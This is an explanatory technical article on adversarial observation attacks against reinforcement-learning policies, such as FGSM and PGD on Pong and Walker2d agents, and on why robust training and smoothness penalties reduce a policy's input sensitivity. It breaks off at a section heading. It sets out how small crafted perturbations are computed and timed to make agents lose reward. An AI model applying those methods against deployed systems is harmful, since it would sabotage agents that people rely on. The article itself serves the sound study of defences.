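# Robust training and input sensitivity in learned policies: why the first lowers the second, and what sensitivity measures say about adversarial robustness

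## Policies, perturbed observations and three meanings of "unchanged"

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, collects rewards and learns to collect more of them. The agent's policy is the function that turns its observations into actions, and in most current work it is a neural network. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the observations can make such a network act badly, even when a person would not notice the changes. Robust training refers to methods that try to preserve a policy's behaviour under such changes. It usually lowers the policy's input sensitivity, which is how much its output changes when its input changes by a given amount.

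"Unchanged" can refer to the network's output, the action the agent takes, or the reward it ends up with. Whether a low sensitivity figure shows that a policy is hard to attack depends on which meaning is used.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, transition probabilities $p$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each time step the agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$, and the agent receives the reward $R(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward from some moment on, with later rewards discounted:

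$$r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Experimenters often train with discounting but report the undiscounted score.

Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, is the usual small example. Two paddles deflect a ball, and the first side to 21 points wins, so the final score difference lies between −21 and +21. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, gave their agent three actions (up, down and stand still) and a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 while play continued. The agent's only input is pixels. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, fed their networks the last four screen images. Several images are needed because one shows where the ball is but not where it is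 going. Each image was 84 by 84 pixels in greyscale, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the four together made 28,224 input numbers.

Some of these networks are deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN outputs a score $Q(s,a)$ for each action, which estimates the return from taking that action now and playing well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest score. Other training algorithms, such as A3C, TRPO and PPO, produce a network that outputs probabilities over actions.

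Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, is an example with continuous actions. The observation is 17 numbers describing the robot's posture and motion, and each action sets the joint torques instead of choosing from a short list of moves. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a walker with PPO. Its network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution over torques, and the agent scored about 4,620 points per episode.

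### What the adversary may alter

Zhang and colleagues also wrote down a formal model of the attack, the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). One step of it goes as follows:

1. The environment is in the true state $s$.
2. An adversary picks an altered observation $\hat{s}$ from a set $B(s)$ of allowed alterations.
3. The agent takes an action drawn from $\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})$, the policy's response to the altered observation.
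4. The environment moves to the next state according to $p(\cdot|s,a)$, starting from the true state.

Their illustration is a car with a wrong GPS reading. The error changes the route the car plans but not the position of the wall. The adversary can represent the worst error a sensor might make, not only a person.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows a broader adversary, which can act on any part of the decision process, including the transition probabilities. Such an adversary can lower the return by changing, for example, friction or mass while the agent observes everything correctly. Input sensitivity is not directly relevant to that case.

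The set $B(s)$ is usually a ball around the true observation: every $\hat{s}$ whose distance from $s$ is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Two measures of distance are common. For a perturbation $\delta = \hat{s} - s$,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An $\ell_\infty$ bound caps the change to each input separately and lets the adversary change all of them at once. An $\ell_2$ bound caps the overall length of the perturbation, so the adversary can make large changes to a few inputs or small changes to many.

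An 8-bit image stores brightness in 256 levels, so neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255 therefore lets the adversary make every pixel one grey level lighter or darker. If it does so to all 28,224 inputs in Pong, the perturbation has an $\ell_2$ length of 168/255, or about 0.66. An adversary with that $\ell_2$ budget could instead move a single pixel two thirds of the way from black to white. Budgets in different norms must be converted before they can be compared, which is why Huang and colleagues scaled theirs by the number of inputs. A pixel budget is also not comparable with the 0.05 that Zhang and colleagues allowed on Walker2d, because that budget applies to normalised posture and motion readings.

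### The two basic attacks

A change of one grey level per pixel can matter because many small effects add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) illustrates this with a linear function $w \cdot x$. Adding $\epsilon$ to each input with a positive weight and subtracting it from each input with a negative weight raises the output by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a linear function of Pong's input, changing each pixel by one grey level in this way raises the output by about $111m$. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

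Neural networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so the same trick works on them with the gradient in place of the weights. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\hat{s} = s + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J(s)).$$

Here $J$ is a loss that grows as the network's output moves away from the right answer. Unlike an image classifier, a policy has no true label, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the policy's preferred action was the right one. A DQN picks the action with the highest score, and a tiny change in the input almost never alters which score is highest, so the gradient of the choice is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore used a softmax to convert the scores to probabilities before taking the gradient, but did not change how the agent chooses actions.

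FGSM takes one step and stops. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones, recomputing the gradient each time:

$$\hat{s}^{\,k+1} = \Pi_{B(s)}\big(\hat{s}^{\,k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(\hat{s}^{\,k}))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi_{B(s)}$ moves the result back into the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD on image classifiers from 100,000 random starting points per image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark library for attacks on agents, uses ten steps of size $\epsilon/10$ by default.

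Researchers first applied both kinds of attack to learned policies in 2017. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, credits the first demonstration to Behzadan and Munir, whose January paper used FGSM and a related method to steer a DQN while it was still learning. In February, Huang and colleagues attacked trained policies on four Atari games. An FGSM budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, often cut the score by half or more. Rounding to 8 bits would erase a perturbation that small, so the attacker has to change the input after it is converted from 8-bit values.

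Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues published the multi-step version in December 2017, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*. They pointed out that making the best action less likely does not necessarily make the worst one more likely, so they changed the loss to target the worst action directly. Mohan and colleagues credit them with bringing PGD to reinforcement learning and with showing that repeated steps often beat a single one. But in the original results, on two simple control tasks, following the gradient for many steps did less damage than either trying several distances along one gradient direction or keeping the worst of many random perturbations.

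### Output, action and return

A perturbation can change the network's output, the agent's action, and the return. In an SA-MDP, the adversary changes only the observation, so the expected return cannot fall unless the agent's choice of action changes somewhere, and that choice cannot change unless the network's output does. But the output can change without changing the action, and the action can change without lowering the expected return, as three frames of Pong show. The scores below are invented and represent a DQN's outputs for up, still and down, in that order.

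| Moment | Scores, true frame | Scores, altered frame | Action | Effect on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball approaching from above | 0.90, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.50, 0.20 | up, then still up | none |
| Ball far away | 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 | up becomes still | none, the paddle has time to recover |
| Ball about to pass above the paddle | 0.90, 0.40, −0.60 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.35 | up becomes down | point lost |

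In the first frame, every score changes by 0.10 and the action stays the same. In the second, no score changes by more than 0.01, but the action changes because the action margin, the gap between the best score and the runner-up, was only 0.01 before the perturbation. Ranking the two frames by the size of the output change would therefore put the one whose action stayed the same above the one whose action changed.

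The last two rows follow a real episode from *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017). When the researchers perturbed a Pong agent's observation at step 84, the agent moved down instead of up and missed the ball. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, did no harm. Across five Atari games, attacking only when the agent strongly preferred one action to another did as much damage as attacking at every step, with a quarter as many perturbations.

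Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared two ways of choosing which frames of Pong to perturb, keeping the number of perturbations nearly constant. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 times an episode, was not particularly effective. Using the same budget on about 120 frames where the agent's value estimate was high was far more damaging. They also noticed that their version of Pong has six action labels but only three distinct effects. An agent can therefore switch labels without changing what the paddle does, and that switch would be counted as a successful attack if success were measured by changed labels.

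In Walker2d, the size of an action change is a poor guide to how much the return falls. At a budget of 0.05, Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that searches for the largest change in the action distribution at every step, and the standard policy's return fell only from 4,620 to 4,469. A second attack, which used a learned estimate of each action's value to find observations that would trigger bad actions, cut the return to 914. The first attack's search is approximate, so it may have missed some larger changes, but a gap this large is hard to explain unless the direction of an action change matters as well as its size.

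*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) describes two attack problems. In the first, the attacker chooses the whole sequence of perturbations to minimise the return. In the second, the attacker chooses at each step the perturbation that changes the policy's output most. An attacker who cannot differentiate through the environment usually has to use the second, so the return measured under that attack may not be the lowest an attacker could cause. Optimising the network's loss better does not guarantee a lower return either. For a DQN on the LunarLander task, Mohan and colleagues averaged the return over a range of perturbation budgets and found that the agent kept 79% of its unattacked return under FGSM and 85% under PGD.

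Guarantees can also cover different quantities. Zhang and colleagues proved for some trained agents that no perturbation within the budget would change the chosen action. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses a lower bound on the expected return, obtained by adding Gaussian noise to the observations over many runs. Individual actions can still change under this guarantee.

### Measuring a change in the action distribution

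When a policy outputs probabilities, "the action changed" becomes a matter of degree. Write $P$ for the action distribution on the true observation and $Q$ for the one on the altered observation. The total variation distance and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence are

$$D_{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a)-Q(a)|, \qquad D_{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

Suppose a perturbation changes the probabilities of up, still and down from $P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ to $Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. The total variation distance is 0.1, the largest change in the probability of any action or group of actions. The KL divergence is about 0.04. Total variation distance always lies between 0 and 1, while KL divergence has no upper limit and generally changes if $P$ and $Q$ are swapped.

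Total variation is easier to interpret, but it is hard to compute for many continuous distributions. Researchers often use KL divergence instead because $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, which guarantees that total variation is small when KL divergence is small. In the example, the bound is 0.14. For two Gaussians with the same spread, as in Walker2d, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between the means, with distance measured in standard deviations.

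Neither measure suits every policy. A DQN puts all its probability on one action, so the total variation distance is 0 if the top action stays the same and 1 if it changes. A perturbation that removes almost all of the action margin still gives a distance of 0. For a deterministic policy with continuous actions, even a slight difference in torque gives a distance of 1, so the ordinary distance between the two actions is more informative.

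### The two questions

The first question is why robust training lowers sensitivity, since its goal does not strictly require it. An agent could keep its return under attack while its actions varied a good deal, provided they varied only when this did not affect the return. Returns alone cannot rule this out. Mohan and colleagues found that a PPO agent on a simulated highway lost no return under any of three attacks, but this could happen either because its actions stayed the same or because they changed harmlessly.

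Low sensitivity implies robustness in the extreme case, since nobody can mislead a policy that ignores its observations, but ignoring them can reduce the return. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, a policy that picks actions at random has an expected return of 50 with or without an adversary. The best policy for the unattacked problem has an expected return of 100, which the adversary can reduce to 0. Useful policies have to respond to what they observe, so for them we need to ask how much return a given amount of sensitivity puts at risk.

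## Theory: why robust training shrinks a policy's response to its inputs

The mechanism is easiest to see in supervised learning, where every input $s$ comes with a correct answer $y$. Training minimises a loss $\ell(s)$, which measures how far the network's output $f(s)$ is from $y$. Policies have no list of correct answers, so explaining the mechanism for them requires a further argument. From here on, $J$ stands for the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs, instead of a loss.

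### The worst-case loss to first order

Robust training replaces the loss at the true input with the largest loss an adversary can cause within the budget. For a small perturbation $\delta$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\ell(s+\delta) = \ell(s) + \nabla\ell(s)\cdot\delta + O(\epsilon^2).$$

The adversary controls only $\delta$, so to first order its best attack is whatever maximises the dot product. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, that is the FGSM step, which gains $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the adversary moves along the gradient and gains $\epsilon$ times the gradient's length. Both cases fit one formula:

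$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(s+\delta) = \ell(s) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla\ell(s)\|_* + O(\epsilon^2).$$

The starred norm is the dual norm, the largest dot product a vector can have with any perturbation of size 1. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$ (the sum of absolute values), and $\ell_2$ is its own dual. If the gradient is $(3,-4)$ and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, an $\ell_\infty$ adversary raises the loss by 0.7 and an $\ell_2$ adversary by 0.5. In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) used this expansion to compare images and concluded that those with larger loss gradients are more vulnerable.

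Minimising the worst-case loss therefore means minimising the sum of the ordinary loss and $\epsilon$ times the size of the gradient. Training can raise the ordinary loss slightly if the gradient shrinks enough to lower the sum.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved a version of this for the common practice of training on equal parts true and attacked inputs. To first order, such training adds a penalty of $\epsilon/2$ times the dual norm of the gradient. This amounts to an $\ell_1$ penalty for FGSM examples and, for $\ell_2$ attacks, to "double backpropagation", which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to help networks generalise.

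They also checked the approximation on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained networks of the same design with either an explicit gradient penalty or attacked images, at many strengths. The curves of average gradient norm against strength almost coincided for the two methods, and multi-step PGD training gave a very similar curve. The networks' vulnerability to an attack of 0.5% of the pixel range, a little over one grey level, depended almost entirely on the gradient norm, whichever training method was used.

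A policy with many inputs can have a large gradient for robust training to shrink. In the linear example from Goodfellow and colleagues, the effect of an attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues noted that standard initialisation makes weights smaller as the number of inputs rises, so the effect grows with the square root instead. For the Pong agent's 28,224 inputs, that is still a factor of 168. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments on enlarged photographs, this growth persisted after ordinary training, while PGD training weakened it and, at high strengths, removed it.

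They also found that as training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. The penalty acts on the training data, which for a policy are the states it visited while learning, so it may not lower sensitivity in other states.

### From the loss to the output

The derivation so far covers only the loss, but input sensitivity is a property of the output. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $J^\top g$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the network's output and $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. If $g$ is close to zero, the loss gradient can be small even when $J$ is large. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, point out that this can happen with cross-entropy and squared error, the two most common losses, when the network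 already fits an example well.

What they could prove is an inequality. For cross-entropy and an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the first-order worst-case loss is at most

$$\ell(s) + \epsilon \sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}(s)|.$$

A small Jacobian is therefore enough to keep the worst-case loss near the ordinary loss, but it is not necessary. Wu and Li note that a penalty built from this upper bound may be too strong, and they multiply it by an adjustable weight.

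A closer link holds when the attack targets the output directly. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, studied PGD training in which the attacker maximises $\|f(\hat s)-f(s)\|_q$, the distance between the outputs on the altered and true inputs, under an $\ell_p$ budget. They proved that it is equivalent to penalising an operator norm of the Jacobian,

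$$\|J(s)\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|J(s)\,v\|_q,$$

which is the most that the network, treated as linear around $s$, can stretch an input change of size 1. When both norms are $\ell_2$, this is the largest singular value of $J$.

The proof covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches between these two cases, so the input space divides into many regions, each with one Jacobian $J$. The theorem requires the entire ball of allowed perturbations to lie inside one region, so that $f(s+\delta)-f(s)$ equals $J\delta$ exactly and the largest output change is $\epsilon$ times the operator norm of $J$. It also requires the attack's step size to go to infinity, so that each update keeps only the direction of the current step and discards the previous position. Under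 these conditions, PGD becomes the power method, a standard algorithm that finds the direction a matrix stretches most by repeatedly multiplying by $J$, then by $J^\top$, and rescaling.

Real perturbation budgets cross region boundaries, so the theorem rarely applies exactly. Roth and colleagues measured how fast the linear approximation breaks down in CIFAR-10 networks. In normally trained networks, the error grew quickly with distance. In adversarially trained networks, the approximation stayed good out to the training budget, even in the adversarial direction, because training had enlarged the linear regions around the data. It did not enlarge the regions around random inputs far from the data. Adversarial training also clearly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian at test images. An explicit penalty on the largest singular value at each training image reduced them too and made the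 networks equally robust. A third method, which limits the weight matrices of all layers without regard to the data, had almost no effect on the singular values or robustness.

The two groups disagree about one-step methods. Roth and colleagues argue that FGSM training and gradient penalties protect poorly against iterative attacks, because one step of the power method seldom finds the direction that the network stretches most. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that one-step and multi-step training offered the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. Part of the difference may be that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested against attacks with a small budget, where first-order methods work best.

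### What curvature adds

The remainder $O(\epsilon^2)$ can exceed the first-order term. For example, if a loss has slope 0.1 and second derivative 10 at the true input, moving the input by $\epsilon$ raises the loss by $0.1\epsilon + 5\epsilon^2$. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the slope contributes 0.001 and the curvature 0.0005. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the slope contributes 0.01 and the curvature 0.05, so a gradient penalty at the true input would miss most of the increase.

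Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, put this in a general bound. Let $\omega(\epsilon)$ be the largest error of the linear approximation over all inputs and all perturbations up to size $\epsilon$. Then

$$\ell(s+\delta) \le \ell(s) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla\ell(s)\|_* + \omega(\epsilon).$$

A robust network needs a small gradient, a small $\omega(\epsilon)$ and a loss at the true input well below the level at which the answer becomes wrong. A ReLU network has no curvature inside a linear region, but its gradient jumps at the region's boundary, so the network can be flat at the true input and steep a short distance away. Training that only penalises the gradient at the true input can leave these steep areas in place, which is a form of gradient masking. PGD training penalises both slope and curvature because it evaluates the loss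 at the input the attack finds.

Finlay and Oberman also showed that curvature can be folded into the gradient penalty. They replaced the hard budget with a cost of $\|\delta\|^2/2\eta$ for a perturbation of size $\|\delta\|$, where a larger $\eta$ means a stronger adversary. If the curvature nowhere exceeds $C$ and $\eta C$ is below 1, the worst case is at most

$$\ell(s) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\nabla\ell(s)\|_*^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta C}.$$

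With $\eta = 0.05$ and $C=10$, the weight is 0.1, twice what it would be without curvature.

### Two small examples

In the first example, the target $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and a linear model with weights $(w_1,w_2)$ receives two features, $y$ itself and a faint copy, $0.1y$. The weights $(1,0)$ use the strong feature, and $(0,10)$ amplify the faint one tenfold. Both output exactly $y$, as do all other weights with $w_1+0.1w_2=1$, so the ordinary loss is the same for all of them.

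Suppose an adversary can change each feature by up to 0.05. The output then moves by at most 0.05 times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.05 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second. The worst-case squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.25. Minimising the worst-case error leads to $(1,0)$, the least sensitive of all the solutions that fit the true data perfectly.

The example also shows that the loss and the output can differ in their sensitivity to the input. At a perfect fit, the gradient of the squared error is zero, so the first-order penalty is zero for both solutions. The entire difference between 0.0025 and 0.25 comes from the curvature term.

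Standard training might have found a good solution anyway. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights ends at about $(0.99, 0.10)$, where the output can move by only 0.054. A large network isn't guaranteed to reach a similarly good solution. Finlay and colleagues explain that, in general, a very flexible model can reach a small training loss with many different functions, and an extra term is needed to select one.

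The second example has one input $s$, equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and the target is $2s$. The model multiplies its input by a weight $w$, and only $w=2$ fits. Suppose that during training the input carries random noise with mean zero and variance 0.25. The expected squared error is

$$(w-2)^2 + 0.25\,w^2,$$

and its minimum is at $w = 2/(1+0.25) = 1.6$. The error on noiseless inputs rises from 0 to 0.16, while the part caused by noise falls from 1.00 to 0.64. Here lower sensitivity costs accuracy on true inputs, whereas in the first example it was free.

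The second term in that formula penalises the squared slope. Finlay and Oberman cite Christopher Bishop's 1995 result that, in general, training with Gaussian noise amounts to a squared $\ell_2$ gradient penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues contrast this with adversarial training, which penalises the dual norm of the gradient.

Worst-case training on the second problem behaves differently from training with noise. If the adversary may shift the input by up to $\epsilon$, the largest squared error is $(|w-2|+\epsilon|w|)^2$. For any $\epsilon$ below 1, the minimum stays at $w=2$, because reducing the weight increases the fitting error by more than it reduces the error the adversary can add. Above 1, the minimum jumps to $w=0$. The threshold is 1 because the adversary can then make $+1$ and $-1$ look the same by shifting both to 0. So a worst-case objective does not always lower sensitivity,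 but it does when several fits are available or when the budget is large enough to make inputs that need different answers look the same.

A more flexible model could output 2 for every input near $+1$ and $-2$ for every input near $-1$, and make the whole change in the gap between them. Roth and colleagues similarly describe the ideal robust classifier as nearly constant within each class and steep at the transitions. Its sensitivity at the data is close to zero, but its global Lipschitz constant is very large.

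### Penalising the change in a policy's output

A policy's objective is the return, which depends on the environment as well as on the network. The direct way to bring in the mechanism above is to leave that objective alone and add a penalty:

$$\text{usual training loss} + \kappa\sum_s \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big).$$

$D$ measures how far apart the two responses are, $\kappa$ is a weight, and the sum runs over states from the agent's own experience. This is smoothness regularisation, which in its purest form requires only that the action not depend on the perturbation, without using information about which action is right.

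Zhang and colleagues derived such a penalty from a bound on lost return that involves the total variation distance. They adapted it to three learning algorithms, changing its form to suit each algorithm's outputs.

For PPO on continuous control, the policy is a Gaussian with mean $\mu(s)$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ that does not depend on the state. They replaced total variation with KL divergence, which gives the SA-PPO penalty:

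$$\tfrac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ expresses the change in units of the policy's randomness. If the mean torque of one joint moves by 0.2, the penalty is 0.08 when the torque's standard deviation is 0.5, and 2 when it is 0.1. Inside one linear region, the largest penalty at a state is half of $\epsilon^2$ times the squared operator norm of the mean's Jacobian, with outputs measured in standard deviations. SA-PPO therefore penalizes input sensitivity almost directly.

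DDPG learns a deterministic policy for continuous actions, where total variation distance cannot tell a small change from a large one. Zhang and colleagues got round this by imagining Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each action. The distance between the two smoothed policies is then roughly proportional to the distance between the two actions divided by $\sigma$. The SA-DDPG penalty is

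$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac1\sigma\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\|_2.$$

The $\pi$ under the root is the number, not the policy. The noise is used only in the derivation, and training only has to keep the actions close together.

For a DQN, the penalty concerns the action margin. Write $a^*$ for the best action at the true state. The SA-DQN penalty is

$$\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\},$$

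where $c$ is a small positive constant. The bracket is positive if some perturbation puts another action ahead of $a^*$. Once $a^*$ leads by at least $c$ under every allowed perturbation, the term sits at $-c$ and exerts no further pressure.

For the three Pong frames with invented scores, suppose that each altered frame is the worst one within the budget and that $c$ is 0.1. In the first frame, "up" still leads by 0.30 after the perturbation, so the term is at its floor, even though every score moved by 0.10. The second frame contributes 0.01 and the third 0.05. The penalty has the same slope everywhere above the floor, so both frames affect training equally strongly, even though only the third leads to a lost point.

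SA-DQN can therefore succeed without making the scores less sensitive, because a wider margin works equally well. But the network cannot widen margins freely, since the ordinary DQN loss ties each score to an expected return. In the second frame, all three actions are worth about the same, so a large margin would make some scores wrong. The network can then do little except make the differences between the scores respond less to the input.

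Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, developed a very similar penalty at about the same time for a different reason. In many physical tasks the state changes smoothly, so similar actions tend to suit nearby states, and a smooth policy should need less data to learn. They used the average of the KL divergences in the two directions for TRPO, a close relative of PPO. For DDPG, they penalised either the squared change in the action or the squared change in the estimated action value. They describe the regulariser as a measure of the policy's local Lipschitz continuity and treat robustness to sensor error as another benefit.

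### The flat spot at the true observation

Each of these penalties contains a maximum over altered observations. For SA-PPO, gradient ascent from the true observation cannot find this maximum, because the gradient there is zero. The output change is zero at the true observation and cannot be negative anywhere, so that point is a minimum. For a policy with mean $\mu(s)=3s$, unit variance and true state 0, for example, the quantity to maximise is $4.5\hat s^2$, whose derivative at 0 is 0. Ascent would never leave the starting point, and the computed penalty would be zero however steep the policy. SA-DQN does not have this problem, because its bracket compares two scores at the same altered observation and generally has a nonzero slope at the true state, so ordinary PGD works.

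Computing the exact maximum is impractical. Even for a linear map, Roth and colleagues list computing the operator norm with an $\ell_\infty$ input bound and an $\ell_2$ output as NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known. Zhang and colleagues used two approximations, one that overestimates the maximum and one that underestimates it.

The first is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with added random noise:

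$$\hat s^{\,k+1} = \Pi_{B(s)}\Big(\hat s^{\,k} + \eta\,\nabla R(\hat s^{\,k}) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi\Big).$$

$R$ is the output change, $\eta$ is the step size, $\xi$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise, and $\beta$ sets the noise's strength. The first noise draw moves the search off the point where the gradient is zero, and after that the gradient points away from the true observation. Zhang and colleagues took ten steps for PPO and five for DDPG. The result is a lower bound because the search may stop at a local maximum. A small penalty can therefore mean either that the policy responds little or that the search missed a point where it responds strongly.

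Convex relaxation gives an upper bound instead. It replaces each ReLU with simpler constraints that all its possible outputs satisfy. If a unit's input lies between $-1$ and 3, the true output follows a bent line from $(-1,0)$ through $(0,0)$ to $(3,3)$, and the relaxation allows the whole triangle with those corners. Maximising the output change over this larger set is tractable, and the result is at least as large as the true maximum. Lowering this bound therefore limits the true output change at the states where it is computed, and the same computation certifies that limit.

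Relaxation gives loose bounds. The relaxation that needs the least compute passes an interval through each layer and does not track how units depend on one another. If two units both carry the value $x$, and the output is their difference, the true output is always 0. But if $x$ is uncertain by $\epsilon$, interval arithmetic allows anything from $-2\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$. Zhang and colleagues combined intervals with a tighter method that works backwards through the network, partly because training on intervals alone is unstable. A loose bound can still penalise sensitivity that the policy does not have, which can make the policy's response flatter than robustness to the attack requires.

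In both cases they phased in the penalty by raising the budget from zero to its final value during training. For SA-DQN, they trained without the penalty for the first quarter of the frames.

### Training for return under attack

The other route is adversarial training, in which the agent learns to maximise its return while an attacker alters its observations. The objective has no term for the size of output changes, but sensitivity still falls because the agent cannot respond differently to two situations it cannot tell apart.

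Suppose an altered observation $\hat s$ belongs to both $B(s_1)$ and $B(s_2)$. The adversary can show it in either state, and the policy will respond with the same distribution $\pi(\cdot|\hat s)$ in both. If the best actions in $s_1$ and $s_2$ differ, that response has to be a compromise. With a budget of $\epsilon$ in a fixed norm, two states share a possible observation whenever they are within $2\epsilon$ of each other, provided every point between them is an allowed observation.

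We can read the second worked example as a control problem. The states are $-1$ and $+1$, the best torques are $-2$ and $+2$, and the loss is the squared error in torque. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the two states have no possible observation in common, so a flexible policy can choose the best torque in both. With $\epsilon=1$, both states can produce the observation 0. If the policy responds to it with torque $a$, the loss is $(a+2)^2$ in state $-1$ and $(a-2)^2$ in state $+1$. Choosing $a=0$ gives a loss of 4 in both states, and any other choice gives a higher loss in one of them.

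In the three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the adversary can make any state look like any other, and in each state one of two actions earns a reward of 1 while the other earns nothing. Of the eight deterministic policies, six use different actions in different states. The adversary can always show these six an observation that triggers the wrong action, so they earn a return of 0 from every starting state. Only the two policies with no sensitivity, which take the same action whatever they observe, earn any return under attack. One earns 0 from the first state and 100 from the other two, and the other earns about 33 from each.

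The argument is much weaker when a state can share an observation only with nearby states. In most of a state space, nearby states require nearly the same action, so sharing an observation adds little loss and forces little change in the policy. Even where the states require different actions, this constrains only the policy's response to the shared observation. In the control problem with $\epsilon=1$, the policy can still output $-2$ and $+2$ at the true observations and jump to 0 in between, since its worst-case loss is 4 either way.

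Adversarial training also ignores output changes that do not matter for the return. For a deterministic policy with continuous actions, let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of action $a$ in state $s$, with later behaviour held fixed. To first order, the most that a perturbation can take away is

$$\epsilon\,\big\|J(s)^\top\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big\|_*, \qquad a=\pi(s).$$

This resembles the gradient penalty from supervised learning, except that the value gradient $\nabla_aQ$ weights the Jacobian. If the torque of one joint has no effect on the value, its row of the Jacobian adds nothing to the penalty, and the policy can vary that torque freely. If the action is already the best one and not at the limit of its range, $\nabla_aQ$ is zero and only the curvature of $Q$ penalises a change. SA-DDPG would penalise changes in both torques in either case.

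What the agent learns also depends on the attack used in training. It learns to compromise over a shared observation only if the attacker shows it that observation, which a weak attacker may not do. If the attacker is so strong that the agent loses whatever it does, the agent has little to learn from. Zhang and colleagues found that simply training on attacked observations often destabilised learning or gave little protection against strong attacks. An agent with memory may not need to compromise, because earlier observations may let it tell $s_1$ from $s_2$ even when the current observation is identical.

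Smoothness regularisation avoids these gaps because it penalises output changes whether or not they would lower the return. For the same reason, it can suppress responses the agent needs. If a small movement of the ball should change the paddle's direction, the penalty discourages that change, and the weight $\kappa$ determines how much of it remains.

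## Theory: what lower sensitivity guarantees about return

A smoothness penalty is useful only if smaller output changes protect the return. Zhang and colleagues derived their penalty from a theorem showing that they do. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar theorem for policies with a limited Lipschitz constant.

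### Two bounds on the lost return

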